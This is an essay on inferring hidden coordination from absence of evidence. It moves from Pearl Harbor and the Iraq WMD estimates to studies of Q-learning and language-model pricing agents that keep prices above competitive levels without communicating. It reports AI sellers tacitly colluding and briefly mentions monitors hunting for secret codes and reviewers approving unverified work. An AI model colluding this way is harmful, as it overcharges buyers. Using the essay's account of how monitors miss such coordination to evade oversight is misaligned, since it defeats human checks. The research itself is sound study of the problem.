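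Much of this story depends on Marks's account. The History Herald's *Between Silk and Cyanide* notes that he first wrote the memoir in the 1980s, some forty years after the events. The official history of SOE in the Low Countries also describes the German deception, so that part is secure, but the "HH" exchange deserves more caution.

### Carriers that went quiet

On 26 November 1941 six Japanese aircraft carriers left the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, and on 7 December their aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Hanyok's *Catching the Fox Unaware* (2008) shows that American naval intelligence still placed the carriers in Japanese home waters that morning.

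The analysts depended almost entirely on radio. They could read very little of the main Japanese naval code, so they tracked who was transmitting, to whom, and from what direction. In early December the carriers seemed to vanish from the traffic, and the summary for 2 December reported "a complete blank of information on the carriers".

The carriers' radio silence didn't alarm anyone very much. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, later said that there had been seven periods of similar uncertainty in the previous six months. If carriers often dropped out of the radio traffic without attacking anyone, one more silence was weak evidence either of an attack or that they were in home waters.

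Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, had a more specific reason for thinking so. He told the congressional Joint Committee that investigated the attack that on 30 November analysts had concluded that the commander of Japan's Third Fleet was at sea, because he had stopped sending messages but was still receiving them. As far as the analysts could tell, the carriers were neither sending nor receiving, and Layton took this to mean that they had no part in the coming operations.

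That would have been sensible if messages to the carriers had still been recognisable. But on 5 November Tokyo had begun addressing its messages to collective call signs and naming the real recipients only in the encrypted text. The carriers were receiving orders and intelligence several times a day. Joseph Rochefort, who ran the radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, had noticed the new procedure, but the analysts still treated the lack of identifiable messages to the carriers as evidence of what the carriers were doing, when it was partly a result of the change in addressing.

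The Japanese also faked the ships' presence by putting regular radio operators from the carriers and their escorts ashore, where they used the ships' old call signs. American listeners knew the operators' individual styles of tapping Morse code and took bearings that pointed to Japanese bases. The operators sent no more than about a dozen such transmissions, but these agreed with what the analysts already believed. Since 1927 the Americans had listened to Japanese exercises in which the main fleet waited near Japan for an American advance. This well-documented baseline was out of date. Admiral Yamamoto had proposed the opposite plan in January 1941, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *How the Japanese Did It* (2009) notes that American intelligence never detected the change.

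Officers defined "home waters" differently. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a later Navy inquiry, Layton understood them to end about 60 miles east of Japan and to exclude the Kuriles. Arthur McCollum, who headed the Far Eastern intelligence section in Washington, included the Kuriles and extended the area roughly to the 180th meridian. By McCollum's definition, the carriers were still in home waters four days into their voyage and nearly a thousand miles out.

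The U.S. Department of Defense's *A New View of Pearl Harbor* blames a shortage of codebreakers rather than Japanese silence or deception. More codebreakers might well have made the silence harmless. But the analysts could also have reported that they didn't know where the carriers were. Layton admitted he had no current information on most of them when Kimmel pressed him on 1 December, yet the written reports included no caveat about the bearings.

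### Weapons that nobody could find

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, a revived nuclear programme and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt since 1991 to revive the nuclear programme. The *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the presidential WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, examined how the agencies had gone wrong.

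Analysts had previously made the opposite mistake. In November 1990, having detected no coordinated nuclear programme, they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than they had thought. They learned from this that Iraq was good at hiding things, and some came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding.

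The commission gives several examples. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes with the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets it had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story" for uranium enrichment. Several human sources said Iraq had no banned weapons left, but intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. Satellite images from 2001 contradicted an account of mobile biological laboratories from an informant code-named Curveball. Analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception, but Curveball had made the story up.

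Concealment can weaken the evidence from a fruitless search but can't reverse it. If Iraq had no weapons, a search for genuine traces of them was bound to find nothing. Suppose the search had a 40% chance of detecting a badly hidden programme and a 5% chance of detecting a well-hidden one. The chance of finding nothing was then 60% or 95% if the weapons existed, compared with 100% if they didn't, so each fruitless search should have made weapons less probable, if only slightly. Likewise, a monitor who searches AI agents' messages for a secret code and finds none may suspect that the agents are hiding it well, but the failed search is no evidence for that suspicion.

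One Iraqi silence did suggest that the country had weapons. Iraq had never properly accounted for stockpiles it had once declared, although a government that had disarmed would seem to have every reason to do so. The commission considered the original suspicion reasonable, but objected that it had hardened into a presumption, so that analysts required proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. They failed to consider that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the stockpiles to get relief from sanctions, while keeping the matter unclear to look strong. One source had said before the war that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because the admission would be suicidal in the Middle East.

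Analysts also misjudged how much activity was normal. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. The analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, and mistook some of the extra sightings for extra activity.

### Heuer's matrix

Walter Slocombe, a member of the WMD Commission, said that the analysts had failed to ask what Iraq would look like without weapons programmes, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, had already designed an eight-step procedure for weighing alternative explanations, which forces analysts to ask such questions. He described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book.

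The analysts list every plausible hypothesis before they evaluate any. They then list the evidence, and for each hypothesis they ask what they should see if it were true and whether any of that is missing. Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007), in *Business and Competitive Analysis*, say to note "the absence as well as the presence of evidence" at this step. Next, they draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis.

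The analysts set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1) because it is not diagnostic. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. Finally, they check whether their conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, report how likely the alternatives are, and list future events that would change their minds.

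Here is how some of the commission's evidence on Iraq might look in such a matrix.

| Evidence | Hidden programmes | Weapons gone, but Iraq kept others guessing | Weapons gone and openly accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq did not account for its declared stockpiles | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The tubes matched those of declared rockets | Consistent, if the rockets were a cover story | Consistent | Consistent |
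| Several human sources said that no weapons remained | Consistent, if they were lying or mistaken | Consistent | Consistent |
| More than 1,000 reports from technical sensors gave no definitive sign of weapons | Consistent, if Iraq hid them well | Consistent | Consistent |

*An illustration of Heuer's method. The ratings are not the commission's.*

The matrix draws attention to the middle hypothesis, which the analysts had neglected, but the method only counts inconsistencies. Open disarmament is the only hypothesis with any evidence against it, so the other two tie, even though hidden programmes need an excuse in three of the four rows. The count ignores how improbable those excuses are and whether they are connected. Suppose each excuse had an even chance of being true. If the three were independent, the evidence in those rows would be eight times as probable without weapons as with them.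 If a single deception campaign explained all three, the evidence would be only twice as probable.

### What happened when analysts used the method

Heuer's chapter calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Experiments have given little support to that claim.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this method on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half received half a day's instruction in the method and then had to use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each of those characteristics was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

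| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how diagnostic each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |

*Results reported by Dhami and colleagues.*

Training made the analysts more careful about the evidence but no more accurate. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. One likely reason accuracy didn't improve is that the method includes no guidance on base rates. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share shows how well that tribe fitted the facts, and the two scored about the same. An analyst who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares could easily have picked the Acanda, whose real probability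 was 8%.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed their instructions and ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone. Most added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think this was an improvement, because it used more of the information. The experiment therefore tested the method as analysts apply it, which may differ from the method Heuer designed.

Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do even worse on real problems, which are messier, though that isn't certain. The experiment gave participants all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, as they did with Iraq. But other experiments have also found little or no overall benefit, and sometimes harm. Asking what each hypothesis predicts is still good practice. A monitor should then estimate how probable the evidence is under each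 one and account for base rates, instead of counting inconsistencies.

### The warnings that nobody remembers

Flyorov and Marks both knew what was normal. Marks had the error rates of agents in other countries, who worked under similar pressure at the same time. Those rates were a better baseline than the old exercises the Americans relied on in 1941, because a change in working conditions would probably have affected error rates in the other countries too.

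People retell these two stories because the suspicions proved correct, so they don't show that a person with a good baseline is usually right. A physicist who noticed a gap in the journals and wrongly inferred a secret weapon would hardly have become famous for it. The failures are also unrepresentative, because they became famous for the harm they caused. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that hindsight also leads critics to overrate how well they would have done in the analysts' place.

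Measuring how often such inferences are right would require a record of every suspicious silence, including those that led to nothing. Kimmel's remark about the carriers provides a small part of that record, although he made it while defending his own conduct. An officer who had warned of an attack every time the carriers' location was unknown would have given seven false warnings in the six months before the correct one.

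## Forced price cuts: testing pricing algorithms for retaliation

Researchers can repeat experiments on pricing algorithms as often as they like, whereas the analysts who lost track of Japan's carriers couldn't rerun the autumn of 1941 to see how often such a silence was harmless. The researchers let two programs compete in a simulated market, force one to cut its price, and record how the other responds. If the other retaliates, the two seem to have learned the kind of enforcement that makes high prices collusive under Harrington's definition. Economists have argued about that inference since 2020, and an audit published in November 2026 has made it look much weaker.

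### How the sellers learn

The Q-learning programs that Banchio and Mantegazza studied had no memory. A program with memory keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every move, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

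new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how far a single result shifts the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The program sometimes chooses an action at random, which lets it learn about actions with low estimates.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs set prices for competing products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous period. Its table therefore had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive benchmark was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often over hundreds of thousands of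 periods. A run ended when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

In the main experiment, which had 1,000 runs, the sellers ended up with 85% of the extra profit monopoly pricing would have earned them over competition. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

### The forced cut of 2020

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program, for a single period, to charge whatever price earned the most against its rival's usual price. The rival kept following its learned strategy throughout, and the first program returned to its own learned strategy after that period.

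The rival typically responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. Where both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut had been large or small. The seller forced to cut gained for one period but lost in the next few, and in more than 95% of cases it lost overall.

Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment, partly because of other results. Programs that gave little weight to future profit, or had no memory of past prices, set nearly competitive prices. Sellers also tended to earn more in settings where the rival responded more harshly. After a small forced cut, both programs, including the one that had made the cut, set even lower prices in the next period. There is no obvious reason why prices that were merely drifting back to their earlier level would first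 move further away from it.

### The same pattern without enforcement

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) used a very simple example to show that programs can produce this pattern without enforcing anything. Two sellers, A and B, each choose between the competitive price and the monopoly price based on the previous period's prices.

| Previous prices | A now charges | B now charges |
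|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

Normally both algorithms charge the high price and each earns 0.338 per period. If an experimenter forces algorithm A to charge the low price once, A earns 0.368 in that period. In the next period both charge the low price and each earns 0.223, and then both return to the high price. A gains 0.030 in the first period and loses 0.115 in the second, which looks just like a punished deviation.

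If B cuts its price, A keeps charging the high price, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 each time, 9% more than it earns now. The high prices last only because B's program never undercuts A on its own.

Only about 43% of 1,000 simulated runs with two prices ended with both sellers following strategies that den Boer and colleagues count as a collusive equilibrium, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Den Boer and colleagues also objected that Calvano and colleagues had mostly reported averages, which can hide runs with no retaliation, and asked for tests of price increases as well as cuts.

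### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of seller programs in the market from the 2020 experiment. After two million periods, they froze the programs so that they could no longer learn or pick prices at random. A frozen program always responds to the same prices in the same way, so its response to every situation can be read from its table.

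They measured prices with a *collusion index*:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The 1,024 pairs averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

The forced cut had the same effect as in 2020. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, which resolves the concern about averages. Both prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs, after an average of 4.7 periods. The seller that cut its price gained 0.035 immediately but lost 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

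Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. This sends customers to the rival, which has nothing to punish. Yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to an average of about 1.51, and prices then returned as before. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported price wars after price increases. The programs in that study sometimes settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them.

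A rival that also lowers its price after a price increase may still be punishing deviations. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues point out that a grim trigger also punishes higher prices, although they find it puzzling that programs should learn to do this. But when a rival responds to increases too, its response to a cut is much weaker evidence of punishment. A rival that lowers its price after 99% of cuts and 94% of increases treats the two almost the same.

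Both responses may instead come from outdated estimates. Once the random choices die out, the programs rarely encounter unusual price combinations, so many of their estimates for those situations probably date from early training, when the rival was choosing at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a random rival is about 1.58. If a program sets a price near that in unfamiliar situations, it will lower its price from 1.78 after a cut, an increase or any other disturbance.

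### Why prices return

Two frozen programs turn each of the 225 price combinations into exactly one next combination, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), prices reached the same resting point or cycle from every starting combination, so they will return to it after any disturbance.

To see how much of this was due to training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled another 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers from the same range, then forced the same price cut.

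| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of resting points or cycles per pair | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Returns to a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

*Results reported by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.*

Training clearly made sellers return to the old prices faster and more reliably. But trained sellers were only about 1.4 times as likely to return as programs that had learned nothing, so a return alone is very weak evidence of enforcement.

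Sellers that return to high prices from every starting point may still punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore go too far when they treat the return as a sign that the sellers are not following a trigger rule. One counterexample is *win-stay lose-shift*, the rule in Harrington's example of a collusive program, which charges the high price only if both sellers charged the same price last time. Den Boer and colleagues count it as a collusive equilibrium for patient sellers, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in its market learned it. Two sellers using this rule return to high prices from every starting point, but if one cuts its price, the punishment is that both charge the low price in the next period before going back to the high one.

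### Strangers and a real punisher

To test whether sellers that had learned to punish price cuts would also punish a new rival, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched the frozen programs at random with partners from other runs. Across 2,000 new pairings, the collusion index averaged 0.134, compared with 0.669 for the original pairs. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, and it fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

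In an earlier experiment with 20 possible prices, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, 2022) also found that collusion broke down when programs faced rivals they had not trained with. They attributed this to *overfitting*, meaning that each program had adapted to the quirks of one rival. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired their programs with new rivals but let them keep learning. The extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

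These results show that the high prices depended on which algorithms were paired, but not whether the pair was enforcing those prices. Two members of a real cartel with their own private signals would also fail to coordinate with strangers. Re-matching also affects different kinds of agents differently. The language-model reviewers in Cahyono's experiment often kept approving unverified work after a fresh copy replaced their partner.

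Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each program with a scripted grim-trigger seller. They started both at a high price, because otherwise the script would have treated the first price it observed as a breach and begun punishing at once. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77%) undercut the script within four periods, which triggered permanently low prices. A seller that anticipated the punishment would have kept its price unchanged, but these programs had not been trained against such an opponent and were frozen, so they couldn't learn from it. The result mainly shows how narrow their training had been. It doesn't establish whether their old partners' responses had discouraged price cuts.

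Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two tables of the same size by hand, one that punished a rival for as long as it undercut and one that never stopped punishing after a rival undercut. Both worked, so the size of the table was not the obstacle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared the programs' responses with the most profitable one-period response and found only a weak average correlation of 0.18. This is weaker evidence, since costly punishment, in Dorner's sense, means giving up short-run profit.

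### The deviation that would have paid

The threat of retaliation can sustain a high price only if no deviation from it is profitable. The 2020 test covered a single price cut, after which the seller returned to its usual strategy. A seller that knew its rival's table could earn more by planning a series of prices, such as by cutting its price when the rival would respond mildly.

Since a frozen rival is entirely predictable, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best possible plan for each seller. Following that plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such sellers.

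This seems to contradict the 2020 results, in which both sellers played a best response in about half of the runs and gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure measures only the gain from changing one choice on the usual path and then going back to the learned strategy. If so, both figures can be correct, because a small gain repeated in every period adds up. With a discount factor of 0.95, a repeated gain worth just under 1% of the seller's total discounted profit comes to 17.5%. But the audit does contradict another claim by Calvano and colleagues, that an opponent, however smart, had very little scope for exploiting the trained programs.

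Training length may explain part of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs of programs until their choices stopped changing, as in 2020, the best plan gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a very small sample, but a 10.4% gain is still a strong incentive to deviate.

The sellers miss this profit because their random choices become rarer, so both programs stay closer to their usual prices and neither learns what a series of cuts would earn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reasoned that a larger choice of prices would leave fewer trials for each price and make coordination harder. The collusion index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. The fixed training time in their experiment may explain some of that fall, since Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which trained until they settled, still earned 70% of the extra profit with 100 prices.

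### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues call collusion *genuine* if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and *spurious* if the programs are just missing chances to earn more. Their best evidence that collusion can be genuine is that prices don't stay high in markets where punishment is impossible or useless. If poor learning were the cause, prices should stay high there too.

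In the 2023 paper, two sellers offered identical goods that cost 1 to supply and customers would buy for up to 2. Programs without memory, which can't punish a rival's price cut, nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also competed when they gave little weight to future profits, but they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when they gave future profits enough weight.

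Those programs explored by choosing actions at random. Others started with estimates that were far too high and lowered them one action at a time, so these programs tried each action in turn. This second group ended at high prices even without memory, and Calvano and colleagues accept that this was spurious collusion.

The comparison is good evidence that the programs with random exploration aren't simply incompetent. It is weaker evidence for enforcement, because removing a program's memory prevents both punishment and habits that depend on the previous period's prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think these habits are what keep prices high.

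Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, found a pattern that looks more like a deliberate price war. In Ye's market, demand varied, and both sellers could see it before setting their prices. After a forced cut, prices dropped quickly and stayed low, often at the competitive level, until they reached certain "restart points" and jumped back up. Every price cut Ye tested lost money on average, although a more elaborate plan might have been profitable.

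The audit also covers only programs that store their estimates in a table, and other algorithms may learn different things. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural networks, which can set any price within a range and apply what they learn about one price to similar ones. In 36% of simulations, the sellers learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. This could happen within 50,000 periods (almost six years at one price change an hour), compared with about a million for the older programs.

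### Measuring a response to defection

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a statistical way to detect punishment. Their monitor groups an agent's actions by whether they followed a rival's defection or cooperation, then compares how often each action occurs in the two groups. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies. If a seller charges the low price 80% of the time after a defection and 10% after cooperation, and the high price otherwise, the distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. The distance is 0 for a seller that ignores its rival.

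Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if punishments of the kind Abreu described sustain a collusive path, the distance must be at least

(1 − δ) × L / (highest profit − lowest profit)

where L is the discounted profit that the punished agent loses, and the other profits are for a single period. This minimum can be very small. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a seller's profit in one period ranges from about 0.09 to 0.43. If a punishment costs 0.208, like the average response in the audit, the minimum is 0.05 × 0.208/0.336, or about 0.03. A seller near that minimum might charge the low price only three percentage points more often after a defection, and a monitor could need thousands of observations to notice. Many punishers will be far easier to detect, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

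The monitor must also label the rival's moves correctly. The guaranteed distance shrinks by twice the error rate, so mislabelling 2% of the moves in each group would eliminate a guaranteed distance of 0.03.

A large distance doesn't prove punishment either. A competitor that matches price cuts to keep its customers will produce a large distance, and so may a program that lowers its price after any disturbance. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that programs that learn to collude have learned Abreu's kind of punishment and cite the 2020 experiment as support, but the audit disputes that reading of the experiment.

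They also subtract the distance from the agent's reward during training, as a penalty. The full method substantially reduced collusion in simulated markets, both where sellers chose prices and where they chose quantities. This suggests that responding to the rival helps keep profits high, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But the penalty discourages every kind of response to a defection, and the method separately steers the agents toward competition, so its success doesn't show that punishment was what kept profits high.

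### When no retaliation comes

If a monitor forces a price cut and sees no response, the rival didn't punish that cut, but prices may still be far above the competitive benchmark. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) trained sellers that used a neural network instead of a lookup table. These sellers kept their profits high without developing robust punishments.

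*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that pricing programs can learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions at all. In these schemes, a program keeps prices high by punishing itself for its own price cuts, so a test that watches only the rival will find nothing. Such programs would also escape the simplest ban that Harrington considered, on programs that take the rival's past prices into account. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that ignoring the rival's prices can even help programs collude. Programs that saw only their own last price learned simpler patterns, and in some markets they could still collude with a rival they hadn't trained with.

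Even when rivals don't punish price cuts, sellers may not make them because there is little to gain. In Frick's simulations without effective punishments, the profitable deviations were typically worth only hundredths of a percent. An independent seller could easily miss a gain that small, so its failure to cut the price is weak evidence of collusion.

The missed gains in the audit were large, but whether they are suspicious depends on what the monitor compares the sellers with. A perfect profit-maximiser would have found the 17.5% gain, and by that standard 1,924 of the 2,048 sellers look suspicious. An independent program that had also stopped experimenting would probably have missed it too. The expected reaction rate should therefore come from programs that learned in the same way, for which a missing price cut may be normal even without a threat of retaliation. Either way, buyers in these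 markets pay about 1.78 for something that competing sellers would offer at 1.47.

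## Language-model sellers and bidders that do not undercut

Q-learning sellers start with no prior knowledge and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. A seller that runs on a language model can reach them within a few dozen periods because the model was trained on a great deal of text about pricing. It also writes down its plans, so a monitor can check its stated reasons as well as its prices. But a language model may have many reasons not to undercut a rival, and most of them don't involve secret coordination.

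### Two sellers and a change of wording

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests two sellers running OpenAI's GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Competing sellers in this market charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.93. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either could raise its profit by about 22% by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, so an independent seller has a clear reason to undercut.

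Each run lasted 300 periods. Before choosing a price, an agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. It wasn't told how demand depended on price or that its rival was a program, and it couldn't send messages.

Fish and her co-authors compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs with each set, pairs of sellers given either one charged more than the competitive price. The profitability wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to nearly monopoly profits. The wording about lower prices led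 to an average price of about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents with either set of instructions said yes 20 times out of 20. The second wording therefore didn't work by giving the agents new information, yet one kind of agent undercut less than the other. When the two kinds met in the same market, the agent less inclined to undercut charged more and earned less.

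### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes suggested that they held back partly to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a finished run and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They erased its other notes and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions, because the notes were erased in both cases.

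Fear of price wars therefore raises prices, but one implanted sentence expressing that fear explains only a small part of the high prices. The implanted sentences had less effect on agents with the profitability wording (0.020, compared with 0.058 for the others). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents were already avoiding price wars without saying so in writing. These agents' prices were also higher to begin with, which left less room for an increase.

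There is little evidence that the agents punished price cuts. When a rival cut its price by ten cents, agents with the profitability wording cut theirs by about one cent in the next period, and the others by even less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller in this market that cared only about its next period's profit would have cut its price by about four cents, so the agents responded less than an ordinary competitor would. These figures are averages over everyday price changes, so they could still hide a few harsh responses.

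*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a replication that gave the same two sets of instructions to DeepSeek-V3.1. The profitability wording again led to higher prices, but sellers given that wording responded *less* to a rival's last price than the others did. If the threat of punishment were keeping prices up, we would expect the strongest responses where prices were highest.

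### Four sellers and four models

In theory, collusion is harder with more sellers, and real competitors may use different models. Lee (2026) tested both conditions in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using four sellers that couldn't communicate. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 and the others don't respond, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per period.

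| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

*Results reported by Lee for the last 50 of 200 periods, with 20 runs per row. Competition would give a share of 0% and monopoly 100%.*

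The Claude sellers settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods and kept it for the rest of the run, passing up the gain from undercutting. Half of the DeepSeek markets instead ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts.

Most of the GPT sellers' markets drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying, which is why GPT's negative figure doesn't mean that its sellers competed. A monitor that looked only at profits would have mistaken this for competition.

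In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 alone would have earned about 0.54 per period instead of 0.03. The sellers would also have earned more if they had all cut their prices together, so a sensible cartel would not have chosen 3.00. Yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A monitor that searched the notes for talk of cooperation would have found a cartel that lowered its members' profits.

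In the mixed markets, DeepSeek was the model that undercut. When it competed with Gemini, its sellers charged 1.79 on average and Gemini's charged 1.85, and DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs. At those prices, a Gemini seller could have raised its profit by about half by cutting to 1.50, if the others had kept their prices unchanged. But across all of Lee's markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22% of the time when a rival had just undercut them, and Claude sellers only 18%.

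These unanswered cuts are evidence against collusion enforced by punishment, although a cartel might tolerate a difference of six cents. Lee compares the pattern to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others profit by charging slightly less. The high prices seem to come mostly from each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices quickly and then barely changed them.

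### Sellers that ended up competing

Not every experiment produces high prices. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and two co-authors at the consultancy Keystone repeated the two-seller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, using the profitability wording and running each market for 3,000 periods instead of 300. Prices fell over time and generally settled at the competitive level. The o3-mini sellers reached it after 500 to 700 periods, while the GPT-4o sellers took longer and sometimes hadn't reached it by the end.

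The experiment is small, with only eight runs per model, and its GPT-4o results are hard to interpret. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4o found the most profitable price just a third of the time. Fish and her co-authors had treated that task as a minimum requirement, because we can learn little about competition from a model that can't price well alone. But o3-mini passed every time, so its convergence to competitive prices is a counterexample. It suggests that high prices after 300 periods can be one stage of a slow search. Even so, a shop that changed its prices once a day would need well over a year to get through 500 periods.

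Bagaria and colleagues suspect that more capable models compete sooner. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and the price averaged 1.79, which doesn't fit that suspicion very well. Those runs also stopped after 300 periods, so both findings could be right.

More time helps only if sellers keep experimenting. In a pilot, Lee extended markets with a single model to 300 periods and found almost the same outcomes at the end as in periods 151 to 200.

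DeepSeek-V3.1 was less inclined to charge high prices than GPT-4. With the wording about lower prices, Garra's sellers charged slightly less than the competitive price on average, and only 29% of runs ended above it. With the profitability wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price.

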